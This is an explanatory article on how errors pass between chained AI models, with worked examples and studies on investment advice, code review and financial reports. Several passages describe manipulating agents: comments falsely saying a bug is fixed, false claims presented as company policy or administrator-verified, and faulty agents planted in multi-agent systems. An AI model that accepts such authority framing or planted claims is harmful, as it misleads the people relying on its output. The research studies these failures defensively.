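# How errors pass between AI models in investment advice, code generation and medical triage

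## What it means for one model to depend on another

Large language models (LLMs) are trained on text and produce text or code in response to an input. They now help to recommend investments, write software and decide which patients staff should see first. Often several models share a job. One reads the source, others calculate or write from its output, and a person sees only the final result. An early error can therefore reach that result without anyone having checked the step where it arose.

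In an invented example, an investment firm wants to know whether a manufacturer carries too much debt. An extraction model reads the annual report, which lists net debt of $120 million and yearly earnings of $60 million, but it drops a digit and returns $12 million for the debt. A second model divides debt by earnings and gets 0.2 instead of 2. A third model then writes that the company has almost no debt and that the client should buy the shares. The division is correct, and the advice is reasonable for a company with a ratio of 0.2. The only error is in the extraction, and the text the client reads doesn't include the incorrect debt figure.

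A sequence like this is a chain, and a handoff is the point at which one model's output becomes another's input. The extraction model is upstream of the other two, which are downstream of it. Any of the three may be an agent, meaning an LLM with a role, tools and the ability to take several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent more strictly, as a system that repeats a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. Under that definition, a fixed series of LLM calls is only a workflow. The difference matters little here, because workflows have error cascades too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, makes this point.

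### Four kinds of dependence

In the debt case, one model depends on another in the most obvious way, by using its output as input. How much it depends on that output varies with what else it receives. If the recommending model receives only the ratio, it has almost nothing to check it against. If it also receives the annual report, it could in principle find the $120 million, though models may not do this in practice.

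Suppose the firm adds a checking model, which compares each extracted figure with the report before the calculation starts. The firm now depends on this model's verdict, and the model can accept a wrong figure or reject a right one. *Correction and Corruption (2026)* uses "correction" for a further model call that turns an unsuccessful output into a successful one, and "corruption" for one that does the reverse. If 90 of 100 extracted figures are right, and the checker corrects five of the ten wrong ones but corrupts five right ones, the firm still has 90 right figures. The paper treats correction and corruption rates as specific to a given model with given instructions, inputs and tasks, so a good record at checking figures is weak evidence that the same model can check recommendations.

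Dependence can also exist when no output passes between the products. Suppose the firm's stock screener, credit report and chat adviser all run on the same underlying model. If that model misreads a certain table layout, all three products misread it, and there is no handoff between them where anyone could place a check. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* predicts that this will become normal if current trends continue, with many agents running on a small number of similar models and sharing their failure modes, security weaknesses and biases.

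The remaining kind is training on another model's output. A year later, the firm trains a smaller, cheaper extraction model on the old one's answers, including the $12 million figure. The new model can then reproduce the old one's errors even after the firm switches the old one off. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), which traces the ancestry of 15 model families through their technical reports, describes a documented case. By its account of the Claude 4 report, Anthropic's developers saw the model repeat hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported) that Claude 3 had produced. The developers concluded that they had accidentally collected Claude 3's outputs from the web and included them in the training data.

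These kinds of dependence need repairs in different places. When a model takes another's output as input, or waits for its verdict, correcting the upstream model helps from the next run onwards but doesn't undo decisions already made. When the fault is in a shared underlying model, the developer usually has to fix it, and may be a different company from the one that sells the product. If a downstream model learned an error in training, it can keep that error even after the source is fixed. Hong and colleagues make a related distinction between static dependencies, where a developer uses the source once, and dynamic ones, where the target relies on it in real time.

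Their taxonomy is finer, with 13 types, but most of those with a model as the source fit the four kinds above. What they call collaboration is the use of outputs as input, while output guardrails and model evaluation are checks. Adaptation produces relatives of one base model, and data generation, annotation and distillation are forms of training on outputs. The kinds can also overlap. For example, developers evaluated Gemini 2.5 on benchmarks judged by the same model, which combines a check with a shared model.

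Dependencies between models are often hard to detect. Hong and colleagues recorded 2,778 distinct dependencies by hand, some of them up to nine steps away from the finished model. The developers of OLMo 3, an unusually open model, deliberately avoided direct dependence on Meta's Llama models because of the licence. OLMo 3 still depended on Llama indirectly, because several steps upstream a Llama model had rewritten prompts in a dataset that the developers used. These maps cover how developers build models but leave out the products that businesses then assemble from them, where dependencies may be no easier to see. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) gives the example of a tablet running medical record software. An update adds an AI-enhanced predictive keyboard that nobody on the ward chose, and a clinician goes on filling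 in patient records without realising that a model now influences what they contain. Any system that later reads those records also depends on that model.

### What the stakes consist of

The stakes of an error that passes between models depend on how likely it is, how many decisions it touches, the loss in each decision, the time until someone notices, and whether anyone can still undo what was decided. Risk managers usually describe a risk by its probability and severity, as Reid and colleagues do in the 2025 report, but that is too coarse for these errors.

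Bank regulators already think partly in these terms. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, tells banks to decide how closely to oversee a model based on what it is for and how much their decisions rest on it, which they can measure by the size of the portfolio. It also tells banks to consider risk in aggregate, including "interactions and dependencies among models" and reliance on common data or assumptions. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast, so banks can use the guidance's terms to describe dependence between LLMs, but it gives them no specific instructions for these models.

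How long errors last and whether they can be reversed vary widely between fields. An essay from the United Nations University contrasts routine tasks, where people fix mistakes quickly, with law, medicine and finance, where errors persist and shape decisions. An investment firm can withdraw a mistaken recommendation before the client trades, but correcting it after the client has bought and the price has fallen does not recover the loss.

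Losses can rise even as the error rate falls, as in another invented example. The firm's analysts write 200 recommendations a week, and 4% of them, or eight, are wrong. Each wrong one costs a client $500 unless the firm reverses it. A colleague finds the mistakes within the week, in time to reverse half of them, so clients lose $2,000 a week. The firm then installs its chain of models, and the error rate drops to 1%, but the chain writes 5,000 recommendations a week, of which 50 are wrong. Nobody notices for four weeks. By then there are 200 wrong recommendations. The firm can reverse only a quarter of them, and the other 150 cost clients $75,000.

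So each recommendation is four times less likely to be wrong, and the loss before anyone intervenes is more than 37 times as large. The comparison is a little unfair to the chain because it sets four weeks against one and leaves out the value of the thousands of correct recommendations, so it cannot settle whether the firm was wise to install the chain. It does show how much the loss depends on the delay. Had someone noticed after one day of a five-day week, the chain would have sent out ten wrong recommendations, still at a 1% error rate, and with the same quarter reversed the loss would have been $3,750.

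### The argument in five premises

The claim that dependence between models raises the stakes is easy to find plausible as a whole, and easier to test in parts. It rests on five premises:

1. Models make errors at these jobs.
2. Downstream models take the errors up.
3. Passing an error on makes it harder to detect.
4. Models that serve as checks share the errors they should catch.
5. The decisions at the end are more numerous, faster or harder to undo than one answer read by one person.

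In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues list the familiar errors: LLMs fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes in wording and misstate their confidence. How often they make these errors depends on the model and the task, and any measured rate is soon out of date.

It is less clear whether downstream models accept the errors they receive. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues say that an LLM agent "typically accepts the flawed input uncritically". They give the hypothetical example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent places rush orders for the larger number, a planning agent reorganises the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but a hypothetical case cannot show that the behaviour is typical.

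Some measurements seem, at first sight, to show little dependence between steps. *CoCoReviewBench (2026)*, a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, reports a check of its own multi-step process that found some errors carried over from earlier steps. But entries with an error at an earlier step accounted for only 15.73% of the erroneous words at the later step on one path through the process, and 3.17% on the other. Most of the final errors arose at the later step, from clean inputs.

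Those percentages need careful reading because the earlier steps were fairly reliable. If few errors enter a chain, inherited errors will be a small share of the total even if every one of them survives to the end. A designer can therefore use the share to decide which step to improve first, but can learn little from it about what happens to an error once it is in the chain. It is also possible to overestimate propagation. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* examined pairs of small models that answered medical questions in sequence, and singled out the cases where the first model was right. The second model still got some of them wrong. Anyone who counts wrong final answers without checking the upstream ones will attribute errors that began at the last step to propagation.

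The debt case makes the premise about detection plausible. At the first handoff, a checker only has to compare "$12 million" with one line of the annual report. At the end, the client would have to doubt a fluent paragraph, ask for the ratio behind it, and then ask where the ratio came from. The premise probably holds more strongly in some fields than in others. In software, as Reid and colleagues observe, programs can verify outputs and errors surface quickly, whereas in law a qualified practitioner has to do the checking.

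The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues gives another hypothetical, this one about checks that share errors. Five fraud-detection agents are all variants of one base model, and fraudsters find a pattern of language that this model misclassifies. All five miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Errors are correlated when two models make mistakes on the same cases more often than independent models would. Few people would dispute that this is a problem when a model checks a near copy of itself, but it takes evidence to show how much of the problem remains when the checker comes from a different developer.

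Finally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support to the premise about decisions. According to Reid and colleagues, it found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents go wrong. But the premise does not require a chain of models, because a single model that answers a million clients directly would also make final decisions faster and more numerous, and so raise the stakes. A chain adds a risk of its own only if errors survive the handoffs and either become harder to see along the way or escape the checks. If downstream models correct more errors than they introduce, connecting them could lower the stakes per decision.

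### Pipelines before LLMs

Of the five premises, the one about uptake has the longest history. In the 2000s, programs that analysed language commonly worked in stages. A tagger labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, a parser used those labels to build the sentence's grammatical structure, and later programs used that structure to work out who did what to whom. In the sentence "The old man the boats", "man" is the verb. If the tagger labels it as a noun, the parser has no verb and produces a wrong structure, even if it applies every rule of grammar correctly. The later programs then cannot correctly work out who did what from that structure.

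Researchers called these cascading errors. In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) traced much of the problem to each stage passing on only its single best guess, which left later stages unable to recover a close alternative. They treated the whole pipeline as one probabilistic model and drew many samples from each stage, so that a less likely label could still be chosen if it led to a better analysis later. This worked because each stage attached probabilities to its labels. In the debt case, the calculating model receives only the words "$12 million", with no probability or alternative figure.

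## How errors add up along a chain, and when they do not

The calculating model that receives "$12 million" carries the extraction model's error forward and can add its own, as can the model after it. A product rule from reliability engineering gives a first estimate of how quickly the risk of error grows as the chain gets longer.

### The product rule

Suppose each of n steps makes an error with probability e, so that it is right with probability 1 − e. If the steps fail independently, the probability that all of them are right is (1 − e)^n. If nothing repairs an error once a step has made it, the chain fails with probability

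1 − (1 − e)^n.

With ten steps and e = 5%, all ten are right with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chain fails about 40% of the time. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), which examines an agent that a business runs in production, uses the same numbers as its baseline. Even if each step is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right falls below half once there are 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) calculate in *GraphFlow* that each step has to be about 99% reliable for a ten-step process to succeed 90% of the time.

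The rule makes some strong assumptions. One is that every error matters, but if the extraction model had returned $121 million instead of $120 million, the ratio would still have rounded to 2 and the advice would have been the same. The rule also assumes that no later step repairs an error, and that a failure at one step does not change the chance of a failure at another. It does not require equal error rates, since one can multiply ten different success rates.

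Morris and colleagues, who work for the company developing the workflow system they describe, concede that these assumptions rarely hold exactly. A shared outage can make several steps fail at once, while retries and human help let some runs finish after a step fails. In their year-long pilot at three clinical sites, 97.08% of 8,728 workflow runs completed. If each run had ten steps, the rule would imply that each step was 99.7% reliable. But a run can complete with a wrong value in it, so a completion rate is weak evidence about errors like the one in the debt case.

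### When steps fail together

Errors in a chain of LLMs are probably not independent. The same badly scanned report can cause errors in both the model that extracts its figures and the model that summarises its text. If every step has to be right and each step's error rate stays the same, positive correlation makes the chain fail less often than the rule predicts.

A chain of ten steps, each with a 5% error rate, averages half an error per run, however the errors are distributed. If errors tend to occur together, some runs contain several, so fewer runs contain any. In the extreme case, all ten steps fail on the same 5% of reports, and the chain fails 5% of the time, compared with about 40% if the errors were independent.

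A milder case is more realistic. Suppose one report in ten has a confusing layout, and each step fails on 32% of these reports but on only 2% of the others. The average error rate per step is still 5%. A ten-step chain fails on 98% of the confusing reports and 18% of the rest, or 26% overall. The mathematical reason is that (1 − x)^n is a convex function of the error rate x, so its average over easy and hard reports is at least as high as its value at the average error rate. Clients whose companies publish the confusing kind of report will still get wrong advice on them almost every time.

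Correlated errors do harm when only one of several answers needs to be right. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability that at least one of two independent providers succeeds, 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their individual success probabilities. If each provider succeeds 95% of the time, the result is 99.75%. If both run on the same model and fail on the same cases, it stays at 95%. A firm adds a checking model to get this kind of redundancy, so shared errors are a much bigger problem between a model and its checker than between two working steps.

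*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, reaches the opposite conclusion about working steps. It infers from its results that step errors are positively correlated, and claims that a correlation of ρ gives a task of T steps a failure probability at least proportional to ε · exp(ρT), where ε is the error rate per step. This can't be right if error rates are fixed, because the expression grows without limit as T increases and a probability can't exceed 1. The chance of at least one error also can't exceed the sum of the steps' separate chances, which is 50% for ten steps at 5% each.

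The observation behind the claim may still be sound. The study found that reliability fell faster with task length than it would if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate. Later steps may be harder, perhaps because the agent has more material to keep track of by then. The error rate would then rise along the chain, which would explain the result without correlated errors.

One error may also make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap may exist because difficult edits fail at every attempt. Under the product rule, the effect would make no difference, because a chain without repair has already failed at its first error. The 57.2% figure is interesting mainly because it shows that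 the agent eventually recovered from a failed edit more than half the time.

### Adding repair

A model of a chain with repair needs two rates. Let a be the probability that a step turns a right input into a wrong output, and c the probability that it corrects a wrong one. If a share w of the outputs is wrong before the step, the share after it is

w(1 − c) + (1 − w)a.

The first part is the old errors that survive, and the second is the new ones. The share stops changing when the step corrects as many errors as it introduces, which happens when wc = (1 − w)a. Solving for w gives w = a/(a + c). With a = 5% and c = 30%, this is 0.05/0.35, or about 14%.

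| Steps so far | Wrong outputs without repair (a = 5%) | With repair, first output wrong 5% of the time | With repair, first output wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.3% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10.4% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 12.6% | 17.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 14.1% | 14.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Without repair, c is zero, the equation reduces to the product rule, and the share of wrong outputs rises towards 100%. With repair, the share levels off at 14%, so the same later steps raise it if the first model is wrong 5% of the time and lower it if the first model is wrong 30% of the time. In the earlier example, the firm's checking model left the share of wrong figures unchanged at 10%, because its c was 5/10 and its a was 5/90, which makes a/(a + c) equal to 10%.

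*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same result for a single model that repeatedly revises its own answer. The derivation assumes that the model is given only its latest answer in each round, and that the two rates, a and c, stay constant across rounds for any given question. In a chain of different models doing different jobs, a and c change at every handoff.

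Correction rates also vary between errors, and averages can hide this. Suppose later models would correct half of the wrong outputs 60% of the time and would never correct the other half. The average correction rate is 30% at the first handoff but only about 17% at the next, because most of the remaining errors are ones that no model will correct. New uncorrectable errors accumulate as they would under the product rule, so the share of wrong outputs doesn't settle at 14%.

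A check after each step follows similar arithmetic. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* splits the two rates into four: how often the checker flags a real error, how often it then repairs it, how often it flags a correct step, and how often its "correction" damages that step. The check helps only if it repairs more errors than it creates, which is hard because there are usually far more correct steps to damage than wrong ones to repair. For example, a checker that flags 80% of errors and repairs 70% of those fixes 56% of all errors. But if it also flags 10% of correct steps and damages half of those, it lowers each step's reliability from 95% to 93%. The ten-step chain then succeeds 49% of the time, compared with 60% without the checker.

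Errors also have to be repaired in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds a state from which a run can't recover. The investment firm reaches this state when the client has bought the shares and the price has fallen. In the paper's illustrative version, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. Without recovery, the system eventually loses about 3% of its surviving runs per step. If runs with an error have a 30% chance of recovering at each step, the long-run loss falls to about 0.4% per step.

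### A chain that reduced its hallucination score

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked errors through 500 chains of AI agents, half with two agents and half with three. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, and wrote about ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The researchers split each response into separate claims and gave the response a hallucination score between 0 and 1, which combined the claims' similarity to reference facts with the verdicts of an LLM judge. A score of 0.4 therefore does not mean that 40% of the claims were false.

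The average score fell from 0.422 for the first response to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. On this measure, error decreased along the chains, as in the last column of the table above.

The setup made errors fairly easy to repair. Every agent received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written, so the third agent could ignore both earlier drafts and answer from its own knowledge, which is reasonable when the subject is photosynthesis. The calculating model in the debt case can't do this, because it can't know a manufacturer's net debt unless someone gives it the figure.

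Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents. Hallucination seems to have decreased partly because the responses contained less. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims across the handoffs, 35.2% of the transitions were corrections and another 19.4% made a hallucinated claim weaker. But in 11.4% the next agent deleted the claim, and in 3.8% it distorted or needlessly removed a factual claim. Hallucinations remained unchanged in 21.3% of transitions and grew worse in 7.3%. A single model working alone had a much worse hallucination score than the three-agent chain, at 0.417, but slightly better factual accuracy, at 0.792.

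It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the chain itself. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents, and LLaMA's equals the average for third agents, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and LLaMA always third. If LLaMA generally scores lower than GPT-5.3 on this measure, the score would fall along the chain even if no agent had read the others' work.

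Comparing all six possible orders helps a little. Chains that ended with LLaMA had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338, so the choice of last model matters a good deal. But GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first, so it did better by 0.08 to 0.09 when it had two drafts to work from. That difference is somewhat more than half of the original fall and is probably a fairer estimate of what the chain contributed.

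Jamshidi and colleagues model the score with an equation of the same form as the repair model, so the score approaches a fixed level. A chain of three agents is too short to test this. They also describe chains of five and seven agents, and runs with planted errors, but report no separate scores for them.

### Large gains, large losses and the 17-fold figure

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of group on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations of model, task and arrangement. In independent groups, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs at the end. In centralised groups, an orchestrating agent hands out the work and reviews the results. Agents in decentralised groups debate with one another, and hybrid groups combine an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents. Single agents and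 groups had the same total budget of tokens, the units of text that models process.

The largest gain, 80.8%, came on financial reasoning, where the centralised arrangement raised the average success rate from 0.349 to 0.631. The largest loss, 70.0%, came on PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where independent agents succeeded 17.0% of the time and a single agent 56.8%. Across all six benchmarks and all arrangements, groups of agents did about as well as single agents, with a mean change of −0.3%.

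Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the tasks. Several agents can study a company's revenue, costs and market at the same time, and another can combine their findings. In PlanCraft, each action changes the inventory available for the next, so the planning doesn't divide well. They also found that extra agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, although it rests on only six benchmarks. It is broadly consistent with the repair model, since a better starting point leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

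The paper is better known for two other figures. According to an earlier version of its abstract, independent agents "amplify errors 17.2×" through unchecked propagation, while centralised coordination limits this to 4.4×. The independent agents exchange no messages, so they cannot inherit errors from one another, and 17.2 cannot be the rate at which errors multiply along a chain.

The figure of 17 isn't a ratio of failure rates either. The paper has two measures of error amplification, one for tasks and one for traces, which are the records of what the agents did during a run. The task-level measure divides the group's failure rate by the single agent's. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time on average and single agents 53.4%, which gives a ratio of 1.18. For centralised groups the ratio is 1.01. Even a group that failed every task would have scored only 1.87, far below 17.

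Kim and colleagues obtained the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 by analysing the tokens in the traces, and these figures are difficult to translate into wrong answers. In the same paper, the rate of factual errors rose by only 4.6% with independent agents. It fell by an average of 22.7% in the three arrangements where agents can check one another, including the centralised one with its 4.4-fold "amplification". Longer traces cannot explain much of the 17.2 either, because independent groups took 11.4 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for single agents.

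The trace-level measure was a weak predictor of success in the paper's regression. Neither its own term (p = 0.658) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332) was significant. Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022), but not after correction for testing 19 coefficients at once. This is not good evidence that propagation is harmless, because the researchers gave each arrangement one fixed amplification value for every benchmark. The regression therefore had only five distinct amplification values and could hardly separate amplification from the other differences between the arrangements.

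### When a chain removes error

An experiment with planted errors is more informative about chains in which each model does rely on the one before. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, built a four-stage pipeline to solve mathematics word problems. The stages extracted the quantities, set up the calculation, computed the result and formatted the answer. The researchers ran 120 problems on four small open-weight models, with and without a wrong value planted in the first stage's output.

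When each stage saw only the output of the one before, the pipeline using the model Phi-4 solved 83% of the problems without the planted error and 19% with it. When the three later stages could also see the original problem, it solved 58% despite the error. Two Qwen models showed much the same pattern. The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved only 20% of the problems even without the planted error, too few for the experiment to detect any harm from the error.

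In the repair model, access to the original problem raises c. To check that the extra text alone was not responsible, Bu and colleagues replaced the words of the problem with blanks, and most of the benefit disappeared. Passing on the full message history was a poor substitute because it also contained the planted error. On the larger Qwen model, where the researchers measured this most closely, giving one later stage access to the problem was enough for nearly all of the improvement. A designer may therefore not need to send the source to every step.

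They also gave the whole problem to one model in a single call. With no planted error, the strict pipeline did worse than the single call on three of the four models, by 13 to 32 percentage points. On Phi-4 the difference was too small to be clear. A chain can therefore repair many of its own errors and still do worse than a single call. When the later stages could see the problem, the pipeline roughly matched the single call on every model except Llama. These were small models with their extended reasoning switched off, and the problems were short enough for one call to handle, so a stronger model on a longer job may lose less when the work is divided.

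Whether a chain adds or removes error therefore depends on how accurate the first output is and what information the later models have. If the first output is often wrong and the later models can return to the source, each handoff is a chance to correct something. Later models that have only a first output that is usually right can do little except keep it or make it worse. The debt case is of this second kind as long as the recommending model receives only the ratio.

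## Why downstream models accept errors and lose the means to catch them

In the debt case, the client gets the same bad advice whether the recommending model never receives the annual report, which it would need to check the claim, or receives the report but accepts the claim without checking it.

The distinction matters for repair because telling a model to be sceptical helps little if it has no source to check against, and supplying the source helps little if the model doesn't consult it. Bu and colleagues' planted-error experiment gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. On Phi-4, the planted error lowered performance by 64 percentage points. Showing the later stages the original problem recovered 39 of those points, but not the other 25. The split could easily be different for other models and tasks.

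### Accepting what one could question

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a reviewing agent accepting an error. A short program was supposed to report whether an account balance ever fell below zero, but it returned "false" even when the balance had gone negative. When the code had no comments, the agent pointed to the faulty line. When someone added a comment saying the bug had been fixed, the agent approved the same line, although it could see the whole program both times. Huang and colleagues found that such comments could mislead all six multi-agent systems they studied.

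In their main experiment, the researchers made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by altering its messages before the other agents read them. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and the other agents were not told that one was faulty. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in one-way chains, 10.5% in flat groups where all agents communicate with one another, and 5.5% in hierarchies.

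The ranking is less informative than it looks because it covers only two systems per structure, and the faulty agent's role varied between them. The faulty agent wrote the code in both chains, but in one hierarchy it was one of two debaters, so the judge also received an answer from an agent that wasn't faulty.

The researchers got better evidence about acceptance by encouraging the agents to object. One chain, made up of an analyst, a coder and a tester, solved 76.2% of a set of programming problems when none of them was faulty. With a faulty coder it solved 43.3% or 40.9%, depending on how the researchers introduced the faults. When they told every agent in its instructions that it could challenge the others' work, the scores rose to 70.7% and 72.0%. The agents had received no new information about the problems, so they must have been letting through many mistakes that they were able to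 find. Adding an agent that inspected and corrected messages also helped, and with both measures the chain solved 75.0% and 73.8%.

Agents also found conspicuous errors easier to reject. Syntax errors did less harm than logic errors. In three of the six systems, performance improved when the researchers raised the share of wrong lines in a message from 40% to 60%, because the other agents then noticed and asked for a correction. In one run, a program for Fibonacci numbers already contained a mistake when the researchers planted another. The second agent objected only to the planted one, but the rewrite fixed both. When an extraction model returns "$12 million" instead of "$120 million", nothing conspicuous in the figure shows the next model that it is wrong.

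Whether agents accept a claim can depend more on its apparent authority than on its content. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim into teams of agents built with six frameworks (software packages for connecting agents) and counted how often it reached the finished work. When the claim was stated plainly, the agents usually rejected or ignored it. The highest rate at which it reached the finished work was 46.7%, for one framework on multi-step calculation problems. When the message presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, the rate was 85% to 100% in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth.

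Authority can also come from an agent's role. In two frameworks where a coordinator directs several workers, Xie and colleagues measured an infection rate of 100% when the false claim started with the coordinator, but only 15.9% and 9.7% when it started with a worker. Huang and colleagues also found that a faulty agent did more harm when it gave instructions than when it wrote the code, but the difference was only seven or eight problems out of 164.

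In another experiment, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's instructions at the start of the work. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice or repeating it, and in the sixth 89.2% did, even though some of the teams included a reviewer. This result is more alarming but harder to interpret, because an agent has good reason to believe its operator about where the data is, and a reviewer that reads only the other agents' work may be unable to tell that the notice is out of date. The result therefore probably reflects both acceptance of the error and loss of the source needed to check it.

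The same distinction may explain why self-review did so badly in their tests. They asked each agent to reread and revise its message before sending it. When the false claim looked authoritative, this kept the claim out of the finished work in at most 5.8% of runs in the three frameworks they tested. A colleague can find a coder's bug by reading the code, but an agent can't establish whether a company policy exists by rereading its message.

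### Adoption as infection

Xie and colleagues describe the spread of a false claim with a model from epidemiology. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t, then

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))[1 − ∏(1 − βs_j(t))],

where the product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. Here β is the chance that one colleague who has adopted the claim passes it on in a given round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim again. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads one such colleague has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in that round, and an agent that reads four has an 84% chance.

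The recovery rate δ plays the same role as the correction rate c in the repair model. When the researchers fitted the equation to their unprotected runs, δ was usually below 0.03 and never above 0.10, far less than the 30% in the worked example above. Some of these runs used a meaningless code word instead of a false claim, and an agent has no reason to correct a code word. But δ was also close to zero in most fits to false claims.

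Xie and colleagues derive from the equation that a claim should spread in its early stages if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A), the spectral radius of the matrix of connections, reflects how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. A one-way chain has no feedback, so its ρ(A) is zero and the condition is never met. Yet in their test with a chain of five agents, the code word reached 92% of them, so the condition can't serve as a warning sign for pipelines like the one in the debt case.

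They also argue that errors become harder to correct as work proceeds. They count the rounds of contaminated work that accumulate before someone intervenes, which was 1.0 when the intervention came at step 2 and 3.9 when it came at step 6. This count would rise with delay even if late corrections were as easy as early ones, but it does measure how much work someone would have to redo.

### Finding the origin with the whole record in view

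A model can fail to trace an error even when it has access to every earlier step. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 agent runs, 443 of which contained errors that nobody had planted. It tested whether 13 models could find the step responsible, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1% of the faulty runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. When the error was in tool use, the five proprietary models found the step only 11.6% of the time on average.

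GPT-5 did worse on longer records, identifying the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of runs with 11 or more. These rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues had discarded every run on which four LLM judges agreed. The task isn't easy for people either, as human annotators initially agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time. But the models in this test were at least told to look for an error, while a model in the middle of a chain is usually told to write the next part.

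### From a cost figure to an approved conclusion

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four GPT-4o mini agents so that only the first works from the source documents. This researcher agent extracts figures from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An analyst agent computes growth rates and ratios from the researcher's text alone, and a writer agent turns the result into a narrative of 300 to 500 words. A reviewer agent then checks that the narrative is internally consistent.

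The chain answered 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions with known answers about company filings. Right after the researcher finished, Singh and Pawar planted a total of 346 errors in its figures. They raised or lowered amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

In one example, an error changes Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst model then calculates an increase of 8.3% over the previous year, and the writer model reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer model, which has no filing to consult, approves the analysis as well structured and soundly reasoned.

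An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. Against that base, the true figure would be a fall of 4%, so the writer has explained an increase that never happened. The reviewer would find nothing wrong, because the amount, the growth rate and the explanation all fit together. (The change in this example is only 12.8%, below the range that Singh and Pawar used, so it is probably an illustration and not one of the 346 errors.)

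They measured detection at each stage in two ways. GPT-4o acted as an auditor and flagged suspicious claims without seeing any source. A simple program compared the numbers in the text with the reference answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's original output. The last column of the table comes from a separate run of the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash without checks.

| Text written by | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors the program detected | Planted figures still in the text (separate run) |
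|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 92.2% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 60.7% |

The steepest fall for both methods came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. In the final text, neither the auditor nor the program caught 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). Singh and Pawar count these as undetected hallucinations.

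But an error can also go undetected because the figure has dropped out of the text. In the separate run, more than a third of the planted figures had disappeared by the end, most of them when the writer condensed the analysis. If the GPT-4o mini chain dropped figures at a similar rate, the program may have found nearly all of those that remained. This is only a possibility, because the two runs used different models and slightly different matching rules. Even when a figure disappears, the error may remain. A writer can leave out the $71.2 billion but keep the 8.3%, which a count of planted figures would miss.

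Another weakness of the auditor's percentages is that Singh and Pawar report no false-alarm rate for GPT-4o. A judge that flags claims freely will catch many errors, but it will also flag many correct statements.

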